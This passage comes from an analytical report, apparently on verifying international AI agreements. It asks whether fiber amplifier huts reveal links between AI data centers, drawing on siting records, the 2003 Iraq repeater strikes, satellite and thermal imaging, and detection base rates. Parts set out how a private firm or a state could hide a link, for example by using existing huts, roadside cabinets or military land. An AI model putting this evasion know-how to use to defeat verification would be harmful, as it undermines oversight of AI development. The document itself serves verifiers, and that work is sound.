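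Nokia's version amplifies four fiber pairs in a single rack slot, so a rack can serve up to 160 pairs. Nokia says it needs over 60 percent less power per pair than separate amplifiers. Ciena claims its system serves up to 128 pairs per rack and reduces power use at amplifier sites by up to 75 percent and space by up to 85 percent. Cisco introduced a competing system in March 2026. Cignal AI's *Cisco debuts optical line system, pluggables to reduce power and footprint* (2026) lists telecom companies, long-haul fiber operators and the largest cloud companies among its intended buyers. Multi-rail equipment in a hut would therefore suggest a very busy route, but it would not show that the traffic is from AI.

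These figures come from the manufacturers, and the savings are maximums, but even a fraction of them would increase what a hut can hold. Amplifiers for all 432 pairs of an 864-fiber cable would fit in three of Nokia's racks or four of Ciena's. The operator could use the rest of a 24-rack building for other cables or choose a much smaller building. An observer could then infer very little about a route's capacity from the size of its huts.

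Power per rack could still go up. If a fiber pair needed 75 W with older equipment and 60 percent less with new equipment, a single rack amplifying 160 pairs would draw 4.8 kW, more than the top of Meta's range. This example combines one company's wattage with another's percentage, so it only illustrates how a rack can draw more power while each fiber pair needs less.

Operators are also building huts with a larger power supply. In September 2025, Lumen (2025), a large American carrier, announced construction at 176 amplifier sites, with shelters that have "up to triple the power density" of traditional ones. Lumen doesn't state the density in kilowatts or define a traditional shelter. Tripling the old 600 to 800 W per rack would give 1.8 to 2.4 kW, at the lower end of Meta's current range, while tripling 2 kW would give 6 kW, well above that range. The lower figure seems more likely if "traditional"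 refers to huts from earlier decades, but the announcement fits either.

New construction on this scale is easy to notice, since 176 sites are a substantial addition to the more than 1,000 huts already in Lumen's network. But so much legitimate construction also makes an undeclared hut harder to pick out. Multi-rail amplifiers could make new construction unnecessary. Ciena says it aims to let operators light additional fibers quickly without adding huts, so a new AI link could start running through existing huts with no visible change outside.

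### Meta's quick-build design

Meta's redesign, ILA Evo, would let a crew install the building and its interior in three to four days, without a crane and with as little concrete as possible. Meta developed the plans with AECOM, the company behind the Atlanta application.

The building would arrive as a flat pack of fiberglass-reinforced panels, light enough for two people to carry. It would stand on steel or fiberglass beams, supported by small concrete pads or steel piles screwed into the ground. A factory would assemble the racks in wheeled groups of six, and four groups would fill a 24-rack building. Ordinary trucks with lift gates could deliver everything.

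Cooling is the main unsolved problem. Meta would let the room warm to more than 35°C, instead of the usual 22°C, because most optical equipment can run continuously at 40°C. It would also move the rectifiers and batteries into outdoor cabinets. Even so, the most efficient cooling methods it studied couldn't remove the heat of 24 racks at 2 kW each. Two heavier systems could, but they might make a crane necessary again. As of January 2025, Meta hadn't chosen between them and was planning a prototype for later that year. The Atlanta application, written about 17 months later for a different client, still specifies concrete buildings with wall-mounted air conditioners.

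If the design works, construction would be harder to catch in progress because it would no longer involve a crane, a heavy transporter or a freshly poured slab, all of which are distinctive. An observer who checked a location every two weeks could easily miss a four-day installation. But the four-day target covers only the building and its interior. Someone would still have to clear the ground, make a driveway, put up a fence, connect the electricity and bring in the cable. Meta also requires the building to last more than 25 years, so an observer who missed the installation would have plenty of time to find the building.

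Mass production could also make hut purchases less useful as evidence of where a route is going. Manufacturers today build each hut for a particular project, but Meta imagines a stockpile of 500 flat-packed buildings ready to ship the next day. A buyer could purchase huts from such a stockpile long before choosing a location.

### Power where the grid is far away

Most huts depend on the grid, which limits where builders can put them. The lot near Atlanta has an overhead three-phase line at its corner. On an empty stretch of route, the builder may have to pay for a new line, which an observer could follow directly to the hut.

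A hut can also generate all its own electricity. Network Connex calls natural gas and propane systems that need no utility connection an emerging option, and expects on-site generation to free builders from many restrictions on location and size. San Diego County approved two hydrogen fuel cells at the Campo site in 2019. The site has a grid connection, so the fuel cells are presumably a backup, but they show that the operator of a working site has considered alternatives to diesel.

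Fuel deliveries also make a large off-grid hut conspicuous. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a hut drawing 120 kW would use almost 800 litres a day. A 10,000-litre tanker would have to come about every 13 days, on a road that might otherwise carry one pickup truck a month. A gas pipeline would avoid the deliveries but would need its own connection.

Solar power suits small loads much better than large ones. In a sunny region, panels produce about 40 W per square metre, averaged over the whole year, including nights. A single Juniper amplifier with a PUE of 3 would need 225 W, or less than 6 m² of panels. A hut drawing 120 kW would need 3,000 m², nearly 40 times its own floor area, and about 1.8 MWh of batteries to get through a 15-hour winter night. In practice, both would need more panels to cope with winter and long cloudy periods.

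Going off-grid would therefore do little to hide a standard commercial hut, because the solar panels or fuel deliveries would be more noticeable than a power line. But for a link with one or two fiber pairs, a few panels and a battery cabinet could replace the utility connection, and the builder could put the hut far from any power line.

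## What records does building a hut leave behind?

In the United States, an ordinary commercial hut leaves records from the choice of land to the sale of capacity, and many of them are public. A single planning file can give the exact plot, the landowner's name and the size of the building. These files are hard to find because local offices hold most of the records and describe huts in different terms. For example, the network operator Zayo reportedly has 13 amplifier sites on its inland route from Oregon to Nevada, but the most accessible public documents place three of them in California and may give the address of a fourth. There is much less evidence from other countries, and we found no siting record for a Chinese hut.

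### From the land to the sales contract

*7 Reasons the AI Era Depends on ILA Huts* (Thomas, 2025) compares building a hut to building a cell tower site without the tower. Thomas manages this kind of work at Network Connex. Before construction starts, the builder looks for accessible land close to the fiber, arranges power and gets permission from the landowner and the local authority. The table shows the records these steps normally create in the United States, although practice varies by state and county.

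| Step | Record | Who holds it | Public? | Information in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or leasing land | Option, deed, easement or lease | County land office; the parties | Deeds yes, leases often not | Plot, buyer, date, sometimes price |
| Zoning | Application, site plan, staff report | City or county planners | Usually, often online | Address, applicant, purpose, size |
| Construction | Building and electrical permits | Local building department | Usually at least a summary | Address, contractor, dates, sometimes electrical capacity |
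| Crossing public land | Right-of-way grant, environmental review | The agency that manages the land | Mostly | Applicant, cable route, sometimes hut sites |
| Connecting power | Service order, meter readings | Electric utility | No | Location, load, connection date |
| Backup power | Generator or fuel-tank permit | Environmental or fire authority | Usually, but small units may be exempt | Address, engine size, fuel |
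| Selling capacity | Route maps, announcements, contracts | Network operator | Maps and announcements only | Route, number of huts; customers in the contracts |

The first record may appear long before construction. In April 2026, a public authority in southern Virginia considered selling Middle Mile Infrastructure, the company behind the planned huts near Atlanta, an option on an easement for fiber facilities. Civic IQ's *Danville-Pittsylvania Regional Industrial Facility Authority Agenda April 2026* (2026) gives the price as $4,500. An option only lets the company acquire the easement later, so it shows interest in the site but not a decision to build. The company may be planning a line from Atlanta into Virginia, but neither this agenda nor the record of the Atlanta huts shows that it is.

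A verifier would learn most about how a site operates from its electricity records. The service order lists the load the customer requested, and the meter readings would show whether consumption later grew. Utilities generally keep both confidential, so an outside analyst would have to estimate the load from the building or its generator, while an inspector with legal powers could ask the utility. But a small amplifier for one private link might use less electricity than a house, so its account would be hard to pick out.

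Backup power doesn't always create a fuel record, and the gas-fired generators near Atlanta wouldn't create one. But AECOM expects the gas company to extend its main along the road to reach the site, and the developer may have to pay for a longer water main for firefighting. Digging up a public road for this work would normally require separate plans and permits.

Operators often publish the number of huts on a route because customers want to know what they are buying. Zayo's line from St. Louis to Indianapolis has four amplifier sites, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Zayo expands fiber network infrastructure including new long haul dark fiber routes* (2023). Zayo's 700-mile (1,130 km) project from Atlanta to Dallas has 16 shelter locations, according to *Protecting Time-to-Revenue Across ILA Hut Deployment* (2026), a brochure from the contractor, Network Connex. If all 16 lie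 between the two cities, the spans average about 66 km. A company that leases dark fiber needs the exact length of every span to plan its amplifiers, so the operator must share the hut locations with customers, presumably in confidence.

### What two county files contain

DeKalb County's *Application of Christina Lewis for a Special Land Use Permit* (2026), the planning staff's report on the huts near Atlanta, gives the address, parcel number, landowner's name and hearing dates. Staff describe three huts, while AECOM wrote that the site might eventually have four. The file also gives the usual spacing, so a reader can tell where this site is and roughly how far away the next ones should be.

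Someone who didn't already know about the site could easily miss the case. The county's zoning rules have no category for fiber huts, so staff chose the closest one, an "attached wireless communication facility". The case title contains that phrase and an individual applicant's name, but not "fiber", "amplifier" or "Middle Mile Infrastructure". AECOM's letter does name the company.

The file is so detailed only because the huts would stand on their own lot. DeKalb County would allow the same huts as an accessory use, meaning a minor addition to another business on the property. Staff suggested that the applicant combine the lot with the neighbouring shopping centre's, partly to improve road access. The project would then need no special permit, though presumably it would still need a building permit. There would be no hearing on the land use and no published analysis of traffic and noise.

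Hearings can also draw attention to a hut. In August 2026, a local advisory council voted 5–3 against the Atlanta project because its members considered the area environmentally sensitive. Planning staff recommended approval, and the county commissioners scheduled their own hearing for 24 September. An operator who wanted to avoid publicity would have good reason to choose a site that needs no hearing.

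The second file, Frederick County's *Lightpath Cablevision, LLC* (2026), covers a larger project in Maryland. Lightpath wants to put three buildings on 5.3 hectares of farmland to "refresh and regenerate" the signals in an 864-fiber cable. Two or three technicians would visit three or four times a month. The staff report comes with a site plan, drawings of the buildings, photographs and an aerial map.

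Here the legal category is "nongovernmental utility", which also covers water, gas and electricity facilities. The land belongs to a separate company, Higher Ground Ventures, LLC. County staff give the date of its deed, 14 November 2025, and the volume and page where the land office recorded it, so a reader can find the land record from the planning file. The staff report doesn't identify the people behind Higher Ground Ventures or explain its relationship to Lightpath. Developers often hold land through separate companies for tax or liability reasons, so this arrangement isn't suspicious in itself, but it would make searching the land records for Lightpath's name less reliable.

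The size of the buildings is harder to explain. Each would have about 710 m² of floor space, nearly nine times as much as one of the Atlanta huts, although a standard hut has room to amplify a cable of this size. Lightpath might want the extra space to rent to customers or to house regenerators, which need separate equipment for every wavelength and take up much more room than amplifiers. Frederick County doesn't state the electrical load, which would help distinguish these possibilities from a small data center. A verifier who read the file would know which site to ask about and which utility record to request.

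Later expansion of a hut should leave records too. Frederick County requires a new approval for any expansion beyond the original permission unless its appeals board has authorized future changes in advance, which Lightpath hasn't requested. San Diego County's file on the Campo site shows how that site developed over two decades.

Neither the Georgia nor the Maryland report identifies the data centers at the ends of the cable or the customers who would use it. AECOM describes the Atlanta huts as part of a regional network for "both private and public network providers". This description is consistent with a link between AI sites, but equally consistent with a network for ordinary internet traffic.

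### Reviews of lines on public land

A company that wants to lay cable across federal property needs a right-of-way grant from the agency that manages the land, often the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) in the western states. The bureau assesses the environmental effects before deciding and usually invites comments, so the public can learn about a route before construction starts.

One example is a 450-mile (720 km) line from Reno to Las Vegas. Fiber Optics Online's *BLM Opens Public Scoping* (2023) carried the Bureau of Land Management's April 2023 request for comments, which mentioned in-line amplifier buildings along the route. In January 2024, the Desert Tortoise Council, a conservation group, commented on the draft assessment. Its letter, *Reno to Las Vegas Fiber Optic Project Preliminary Environmental Assessment* (2024), includes the serial numbers of the long-term and short-term grants,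 which anyone can use to request the right files.

An application may include a map of the powered sites. Ambler Access' *Information for BLM SF299 Application Communications Amendment*, written for a road project in Alaska, responds to a request for a map of the project's fiber line, regeneration sites and manholes by referring the Bureau of Land Management to an attachment.

Federal files tend to be better evidence of the cable than of the huts, though, because builders often put huts on private land. An older Bureau of Land Management decision approved a line through Colorado, Wyoming and Utah for IXC, a telecom company. IXC planned nine optical amplifiers and two regeneration stations, with ten of the eleven sites on private land. The bureau expected the work to disturb 1.8 acres per mile and about 1,113 acres in total, which implies a route of roughly 620 miles (1,000 km). Eleven sites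 would divide it into spans of about 83 km. The decision gives the number of sites, but a reader would probably have to find most of their exact locations in county records.

Private land is practical for a hut because the builder can choose a plot with road access and a nearby power line, and can buy it without waiting for a federal grant. The cable has to cross whatever land lies between its ends, which may include federal land. A searcher can therefore use federal records to establish the route, and then search far fewer county offices for the huts.

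### Zayo's inland route

Zayo's line from Umatilla, Oregon, to Reno, Nevada, is a good test of how much these records contain. It crosses three states and both private and federal land, and Zayo markets it for AI. The project already had an anchor tenant when Zayo first announced it, but Telecompetitor's *Zayo Announces New Long Haul Dark Fiber Route* describes the tenant only as a "webscale customer".

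Zayo has since completed the route and gives its length as 622 miles, or 1,001 km. Data Center Frontier's *Zayo, NVIDIA Build the Long-Haul Backbone for Distributed AI* and Converge Digest's *Zayo Completes 622-Mile AI-Ready Umatilla–Prineville–Reno Route* both report 13 amplifier sites owned by Zayo. If all of them lie between the terminal sites, they create 14 spans:

1,001 km ÷ 14 ≈ 71.5 km

That is a little below the industry's usual 80 to 100 km, and the route has one more hut than the minimum needed to keep spans to 80 km or less. The true average would be shorter if the line also used other companies' huts, and longer if some of the 13 sites were at the ends of the route.

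Public reviews cover the southern part of the route, from Prineville to Reno. CEQAnet's *SCH Number 2021030143*, an entry in California's database of environmental reviews, lists this part as 433.8 miles (698 km) long. The remaining 300 km or so of the route runs between Umatilla and Prineville. At the average spacing, this northern stretch would have around four huts, which the Prineville to Reno reviews would not cover.

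The most detailed document on the cable is the Bureau of Land Management's *Zayo Prineville–Reno Fiber-Optic Project Environmental Assessment* (2022). The bureau manages the land along 93 miles of the route, just over a fifth of the distance from Prineville to Reno. The assessment lists every survey section of this land that the cable would cross. A section is normally one square mile, so a reader can trace the cable quite precisely. The construction plan includes underground access boxes every 760 to 1,070 metres and signs roughly every 150 metres to mark the buried conduit, but no amplifier buildings.

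Other agencies reviewed their own land. The U.S. Forest Service's *Zayo Fiber Optic Cable Installation* describes 32 miles of cable along a highway in Oregon and another 1.5 miles through a national forest. The agency used a categorical exclusion, a simplified procedure for projects that it expects to have little environmental effect. It produces a short decision memo instead of a full assessment, which gives readers less information.

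California's entry mentions three small amplifier buildings. The line crosses 193.9 miles (312 km) of the state, in Modoc, Lassen and Sierra counties. Three huts would divide that distance into four parts averaging 78 km, so at least one span that includes Californian fiber must be 78 km or longer, which exceeds the route's average spacing of 71.5 km. The full environmental study behind the entry would normally map or describe each building's location.

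Zayo built a single hut in California before the cable reached it, while waiting for the state to approve the rest of its section there. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that gave Zayo a grant to improve rural internet access along the route, reported this in its *Finding of No Significant Impact* (2023). NTIA describes the amplifier stations as about 11 feet (3.4 m) high but doesn't give the finished hut's address. A hut can evidently be built before its cable arrives, so someone who checked only along existing cables might miss early evidence of a new route.

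*Land Use File SPR1-26-0001, Zayo* (2026), from the City of La Pine, Oregon, gives the street address and tax lot of a Zayo project on Highway 97, which the cable follows in this area. A design company submitted the application in February 2026. The project might be a hut or an extension to one, but its name and location alone don't prove that.

These documents account for three of the 13 sites by state and possibly one more by address. More detailed files probably exist for many of the others, and a researcher could request them county by county. The researcher could narrow the search, since the federal files show which highways the cable follows and the amplifiers limit how far apart the huts can be. If one hut is known and the next is 60 to 100 km away along the cable, the search covers about 40 km of road in each direction.

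A similar building can still mislead a searcher. City of Prineville's *Final Decision* (2008) concerns a 12-by-20-foot prefabricated building beside a highway into the town. The building was for a local internet provider, Bend Broadband, and would hold switching equipment to serve the town, not long-distance amplifiers. It stands out in a search because Zayo's route also passes through Prineville.

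### Why records may be missing

Existing huts are the largest gap in the records. Renting racks in one creates a private contract and perhaps an electrical permit, but no new land purchase or zoning case. Data Center Frontier reports that Zayo's current expansion consists of about 3,000 miles of new routes and more than 5,000 miles of additions to existing ones. Additions can still involve construction, as they do between Atlanta and Dallas, where Network Connex worked on three huts. But if an existing hut has enough space and power, a new link can start operating without creating any public siting record.

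Inconsistent names make the remaining records harder to collect. Officials called similar facilities an "attached wireless communication facility" in Georgia, a "nongovernmental utility" in Maryland and a "fiber optic relay facility" in Idaho. A design company may sign the application, as in La Pine, and a separate company may own the land, as in Maryland. A national search would require a long list of terms and company names and would still miss files that aren't online.

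Responsibility for a single route is also divided. Five Bureau of Land Management field offices manage parts of the land between Prineville and Reno, and the Forest Service and the Fish and Wildlife Service each chose to do its own review. County and city offices are also involved when huts are on private land. There doesn't appear to be a public national register of these files.

Secrecy has been a smaller obstacle in the American examples. Agencies can withhold some information about critical infrastructure, but DeKalb and Frederick counties both published exact plots, building sizes and maintenance schedules. NTIA mentions confidential studies for the Zayo route, but they concern places that matter to Native American tribes. Operators seem to treat customer names as more sensitive than hut locations, which makes it harder for a verifier to find out whether a route connects AI sites.

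All these records exist only if the builder asks for permission. A private company evading an agreement would visibly break local law if it built a hut without permits, and a neighbour's complaint could expose it. A national government could build on a military base, where local zoning usually doesn't apply, or order an agency to keep the file secret. Records are therefore much better evidence against a private evader than against a state hiding its own link. They may still be useful against a state if an inspector can compare them with the buildings on the ground, because a powered hut without the usual files would need an explanation.

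### Europe and China

European huts may leave thinner planning files than American ones. EXA Infrastructure uses standardized steel cabins that it can usually install "without complex building permits". A simple notification might replace the kind of hearing that DeKalb County held, which would leave fewer drawings and neighbours' comments. EXA always uses purpose-built facilities instead of converting older telecom buildings, and it must secure land and electricity for each site, so records of both should exist even where the planning file is short.

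EXA's description comes from the company itself and covers Europe as a whole. Building rules and access to land records differ between European countries, and the research for this report found no planning file for a named hut in any of them. It is therefore unclear whether an analyst could locate a hut in Germany or France, for example, as precisely as in Maryland.

The search found no land records, building permits, environmental reviews or operators' site lists for amplifier huts in China. This doesn't show that China keeps such records secret, since local governments may publish some of them in Chinese. The large telecom operators are state-owned, so their procurement notices would be a sensible place to look for construction contracts. Chinese engineers call these facilities optical amplifier stations (*guangfang zhan*) or relay stations (*zhongji zhan*), though the second term can also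 refer to radio equipment.

Until someone finds such records, negotiators of an agreement between the United States and China can't assume that both sides have equal access. A Chinese analyst can read about the Atlanta huts on a county website, but an American analyst has no comparable Chinese file. The parties could reduce this difference by exchanging lists of huts with their locations, owners and electrical loads. Inspectors could then visit a sample and compare the lists with land and utility records, but they would need another way to find a hut that the host had left off every list.

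## Can huts be found from the air?

An inspector who can't rely on the host's list of huts could look for the buildings from above. The best precedent is Iraq, where American commanders before the 2003 invasion couldn't locate the buried fiber connecting Baghdad with the south, but found repeater stations along it and bombed them. Commercial satellites can photograph a standard hut in reasonable detail, but telling it from other small buildings is much harder, as is spotting the roadside cabinet that a single private link might use. Looking for heat is unlikely to help much.

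### The search for Iraq's repeaters

From 1992, American and allied aircraft enforced a no-fly zone over southern Iraq, and Iraqi forces often fired at them. A fiber-optic network connected Iraq's radars, command posts and anti-aircraft weapons. *U.S. Attacked Iraqi Defenses Starting in 2002* (Gordon, 2003), a New York Times article, revealed how the allies had attacked that network. It draws on an internal briefing and an interview that Lieutenant General T. Michael Moseley, who commanded the air campaign, gave.

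The plan, called Southern Focus, ran from June 2002 until the invasion in March 2003. Commanders first used spy satellites, U-2 aircraft and reconnaissance drones to identify targets. One priority was the fiber that carried military messages from Baghdad to Basra and Nasiriyah in the south. Gordon writes that the buried cables were "impossible to locate", so commanders focused on the "cable repeater stations" that relayed the signals. He doesn't say whether the stations contained amplifiers or regenerators, but both need power at a fixed site.

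Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File* (2003) suggests that Iraq's fiber-optic cable wasn't completely hidden. Starting in mid-2002, analysts combined images from satellites, U-2s and other sources into a grid map of Iraq. Surveillance aircraft noted any construction or repair of the air defense network. A senior Pentagon official recalled seeing trenches and resolving to remember "where I saw that backhoe". The allies mapped the "fiber-optic vaults" and some of the wiring between sites.

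The two accounts can both be true if the cable was visible only while someone was digging. A fresh trench is easy to see from the air. Once the soil has settled, an analyst may know only that a cable passes somewhere nearby, which isn't enough to aim a bomb at something a few centimetres wide. A repeater is probably also a better target, because a repair crew can splice a cut cable but has to replace a destroyed repeater.

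Military announcements from the time confirm that aircraft hit such sites. On 22 November 2002, they struck "unmanned communications facilities" south of Al Amarah, according to the U.S. Department of Defense (2002). On 1 December, they hit communication sites between Al Kut and Nasiriyah. The U.S. Air Force's *Coalition forces drop leaflets in Iraq* (2002) reports that aircraft dropped 240,000 leaflets over the area the next day, many urging Iraqi soldiers not to repair the equipment. A similar leaflet, in the University of Rochester's *Fiber Optic Leaflet, Operation Iraqi Freedom*, warns that repairing military fiber cables "places your life at risk". On 15 December, aircraft struck repeater sites and a mobile radar at An Nasiriyah and Basra.

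During the build-up to the Iraq war, aircraft struck two cable repeater sites between Al Kut and An Nasiriyah, according to a Reuters report in the NZ Herald, *US and British aircraft attack Iraqi 'no-fly' zone*. After the invasion began, the U.S. Air Force's *Coalition forces strike key target* (2003) reported that two aircraft had targeted a repeater station at Bay Ji, about 160 km north of Baghdad, on 31 March 2003.

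The allies dropped 606 bombs on 391 targets during Southern Focus, by Moseley's count. Gordon also gives a total of 349 targets without explaining the difference, and neither total separates repeaters from radars, missile sites and command centers. Moseley considered the attacks on the fiber a success: "we were breaking them up faster than he could fix them."

These reports don't list every station, so they give only a rough idea of the spacing. Al Kut and An Nasiriyah are about 165 km apart in a straight line. If the fiber between them was 1.4 times as long, as on the St. Louis–Tulsa route, it ran for about 230 km. If both repeaters were on that cable and both towns had equipment, the cable had three spans averaging 77 km, or 55 km if it was perfectly straight. Any other stations on the cable that the aircraft didn't strike that day would make the true spans shorter, so 77 km is closer to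 a maximum than a best guess.

Modern huts usually stand 80 to 100 km apart. Iraq's stations were probably closer together, so the searchers had more of them to find per kilometre.

### How much the Iraqi case proves

A determined state can find the powered sites along a cable even when it can't locate the cable itself precisely enough to attack. The Iraqi sites also seem to have been small. In the Air Force news report *OIF veterans discuss lessons*, Haag quotes Moseley as saying that the repeaters were "about the size of a manhole cover". He may have meant the visible top of an underground vault, but either way the target was far smaller than an American hut.

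None of the published accounts explains how the searchers identified an individual station. They could have found a vault by watching its construction or following an access track, and they may also have had information from people who worked on the network. Their success therefore doesn't show that an analyst could pick out an object of that size from images alone.

The allies had known about the network for years. In December 1998, an American general showed reporters a photo of a bombed military cable repeater station in Basra (DVIDS, *Bomb damage assessment photo of the Al Basrah Military Cable Repeater Station*, 2025). In February 2001, 24 aircraft struck five air defense sites to disrupt a fiber network that China was installing for the Iraqi military, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War Before the War* (2004). China denied building it. The network was no secret by then,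 and Brown's *Fiber forms a geopolitical triangle* discussed it in a telecom trade magazine soon after the raid. The searchers also knew which cities the fiber connected, but an inspector looking for an undeclared link might not.

Few verifiers could match the allies' effort, either. Gordon reports 21,736 allied flights over southern Iraq during Southern Focus. *Southern Iraq*, an official Air Force history (Jamieson 2015), puts the number at nearly 800 a day in the last weeks before the war. Most of these flights weren't looking for repeaters, but they gave the allies many chances to notice a new trench or a repair crew. The station struck at Bay Ji is an exception. The town lies between the northern and southern no-fly zones, so the allies presumably located the station through satellites, U-2s or other intelligence rather than routine patrols, although the war had been underway for eleven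 days by the time of the strike.

Moseley's claim of success is also weak evidence of how many stations the allies found. Destroying one repeater cuts the whole route until somebody repairs it, so the allies could have broken up the network while overlooking most of its stations. No published account mentions a missed repeater or a bomb that hit another building by mistake. An inspector would need to know how often each happens.

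An attacker can also test a guess by bombing the building and seeing whether the enemy sends a repair crew or switches to other channels. The strikes pushed Iraqi commanders onto radio and mobile phones, for example. A peacetime inspector who suspects that a building is a hut has to visit it, ask about it or find its records.

Almost everything known about the search comes from the people who ran it. The Air Force Association's *Gulf War II* (2003) calls the fiber network a key target, but it takes its bombing figures from Gordon's article. Jamieson mentions attacks on military communications but says nothing about fiber. There is good evidence that the allies bombed repeaters, but much less about how hard the repeaters were to find.

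### A hut in a commercial satellite image

The sharpest satellite images that companies routinely sell have pixels about 30 cm across. Others have 50 cm pixels, and some satellites photograph most of the world's land almost daily with pixels of about 3 m. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10 m pixels. The table shows roughly how many pixels an object would fill if its edges lined up with the pixel grid.

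| Object | 30 cm | 50 cm | 3 m | 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced compound, 30 × 30 m | 10,000 | 3,600 | 100 | 9 |
| Standard hut, 7.3 × 11 m | 890 | 320 | 9 | less than 1 |
| Small hut, 3.7 × 9.8 m | 400 | 145 | 4 | less than 1 |
| Roadside cabinet, 1 × 1 m | 11 | 4 | less than 1 | less than 1 |
| Manhole cover, 60 cm wide | 3 | 1 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

At 30 cm resolution, a standard hut is about 24 pixels wide and 37 long. An analyst could see its rectangular roof, the gravel yard, the driveway and probably the generator. The chain-link fence is thinner than a pixel, but its line may show up as a shadow or a change in the ground. In the daily 3 m images, the hut would be a bright patch of nine pixels. Those images could show that someone had cleared a plot and built on it, and the analyst could then order a sharper image.

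A cabinet for a private link would fill only about eleven pixels even in the best images, so it could be mistaken for a parked trailer or a water tank. An Iraqi repeater of the size Moseley described would fill about three pixels. Military satellites, low-flying aircraft and drones can take much sharper pictures, which is one reason the Iraqi search is a poor guide to what an outside analyst could do.

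Even when a hut is visible from the air, it can be hard to distinguish from other small buildings. The shelter at the foot of a cell tower may have the same size, fence and generator, but the tower's shadow usually identifies it. When the sun is 45° above the horizon, a 50 m mast casts a 50 m shadow, while a hut 3.8 m high casts one of less than 4 m. Other buildings that can look similar from above lack such a distinguishing feature. These include the small windowless buildings at pipeline valves and pumping stations, railway signal huts, water utilities' pump houses and farm sheds.

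Long-haul cables follow railways, pipelines and roads. Searching only along these corridors rules out many irrelevant buildings, but it leaves those most likely to be mistaken for amplifier huts. Street-level images would help with some of them. An operator's sign on the fence or a cable marker by the road might show whether a building is an amplifier hut, but someone hiding a link would leave both out.

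### The cable during construction

Another approach, as with the backhoe in Iraq, is to look for the cable while crews are laying it. IXC's line through Colorado, Wyoming and Utah was expected to disturb 1.8 acres per mile, which averages out to a strip about 4.5 m wide. In an image with 3 m pixels, the strip would be one or two pixels across, but it would continue for hundreds of kilometres, and both people and software find long lines more easily than isolated dots.

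A hut stands for decades, but the scar from a cable trench fades as plants grow back, and in ploughed fields it may vanish within a season. Satellite companies keep their old images, so an analyst who suspects a route could look for the scar in images from the months when crews would have dug the trench. This doesn't help if the company pulled new fiber through an existing conduit, or if its crews laid the cable beside a road that other workers were already digging up.

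An analyst's experience with a place can matter as much as image resolution. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the Iraq war, an analyst who had spent nearly four months studying Iraqi airfields noticed a missile system that had been absent from pictures taken five hours earlier. Analysts assigned to a few suspected corridors could learn them in a similar way. They would need fewer images because the changes they were looking for take days or weeks, but a hut is much less distinctive than a missile system.

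### Searching automatically

Nobody could study a whole country this way by eye, so a national search would need software that recognizes huts. To help train it, an engineer could collect satellite images of the plots identified in the American planning files. Software trained on American concrete buildings might do badly with EXA Infrastructure's steel cabins in Europe, and worse in China, where there are no confirmed sites to train it on.

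Even accurate software would produce many false alarms, because huts are so rare. The United States has roughly 130 million buildings. Suppose that 5,000 of them are amplifier huts, and that the software finds 90 percent of the huts and mistakes one in a thousand other buildings for a hut. These rates are assumptions for the sake of the example, not test results. The search would flag:

- 4,500 real huts
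- about 130,000 other buildings

Only one in thirty flagged buildings would be a hut, so an analyst would have to check each flagged building by hand or against other records.

The same software would do far better along a known route. If a 1,000 km cable has twelve huts and 5,000 other buildings close to it, the software would flag about eleven of the huts and five of the other buildings. The expected spacing between huts would help to remove the false alarms, because a flagged shed 5 km from a confirmed hut is less likely to be the next site than one 80 km away.

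Knowing only the two ends of a link is much less useful. St. Louis and Tulsa are about 580 km apart. If a searcher knew that a cable between them was 800 km long, but not where it ran, any point on it could lie within an ellipse around the two cities:

area = π × 400 km × 275 km ≈ 350,000 km²

That is about the size of Germany. A searcher who knew the route and checked 200 m on each side would need to cover only 320 km², about a thousandth of the area. The roads, railways and pipelines between the cities would considerably narrow the search without a known route, but there would still be many possible combinations of them.

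A long link has several huts to find, but the first is hard to confirm without knowing the route. Automatic detection is therefore probably most practical for checking declared cables and routes already found in land records. A hut that appears in the images but not on the host's list would then stand out.

### Whether the heat is visible

Nearly all the electricity a hut uses ends up as heat. A standard commercial hut drawing 120 kW releases as much heat as about 80 room heaters of 1.5 kW each, running day and night. This heat may still be hard to detect from orbit, because thermal satellites measure surface temperature averaged over each pixel.

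The free Landsat satellites have thermal pixels about 100 m across, so a hut would share its pixel with almost a hectare of land. If the heat were spread evenly over that area, it would come to 12 W per square metre. At 15°C, a surface gives off about 5.4 W more infrared light per square metre for every degree that it warms. The largest possible increase in the pixel's temperature is therefore:

12 ÷ 5.4 ≈ 2.2°C

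The real increase would be much smaller because air conditioners release most of the heat as warm air, which the wind carries away and these sensors barely detect. Neighbouring patches of grass, gravel and asphalt can differ by several degrees, so a hut would not stand out.

Sharper thermal images are more promising. HotSat-1, a commercial satellite that launched in 2023 and failed later that year, took images with pixels about 3.5 m across. A standard hut would fill six or seven of them. The roof might still not stand out, because the building is insulated and its operator normally keeps it at about 22°C inside. The hottest parts are the air conditioners' outdoor coils. In the usual American design, these are mounted on the walls, which are hard to see from directly overhead. An image taken at an angle on a cold, still night might show a warm strip along one side.

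Such images would be most useful for checking a building that an analyst has already found. A hut operates all year, so it should give off heat on every clear night, unlike an empty farm shed. A cell-tower shelter or a pumping station may also run constantly, so a steady heat signal would narrow the possibilities but not prove that the building is an amplifier hut.

An amplifier for one private link would be practically invisible from the air. With cooling and other overheads, it would release about 225 W of heat. Strong sunlight delivers up to 1,000 W to the top of a cabinet one metre square, so during the day the sun would heat the cabinet more than the equipment inside would. At night, the cabinet's heat would have to stand out from rocks and walls that were still warm from the day.

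Thermal imaging is better suited to the sites at the ends of a link than to huts. A data center with 5,000 H100s, drawing 6 MW, would release fifty times as much heat as a standard hut. That heat would average 600 W per square metre over a single Landsat pixel. Even if only a small part of it warmed the roof and cooling equipment, the building could be several degrees warmer than its surroundings.

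## Does a hut show that two AI sites are linked?

A hut is good evidence that a long cable runs past it, but very weak evidence that the cable connects two AI sites. The amplifiers inside have no use except on a long cable, but dozens of customers can send data through the same amplifiers. An inspector can also infer that the cable could carry a lot of data, but not how much it actually carries.

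Zayo's current expansion shows that a fiber route can be well documented without its user being known. In April 2026, Zayo named fifteen corridors where it was adding fiber, but described its main customer only as "a leading global AI infrastructure partner". On 6 August, it announced that it was working with Nvidia on what appears to be the same program. For almost four months, someone looking for new huts between Denver and Chicago could not have learned from them whose data they would carry. A Zayo spokesperson said that Nvidia is a customer, not a co-owner, and that the remaining capacity is open to other customers (Casper, 2026, *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic*). The August announcement doesn't name the data centers that Nvidia's share will connect.

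### How a new user joins an existing route

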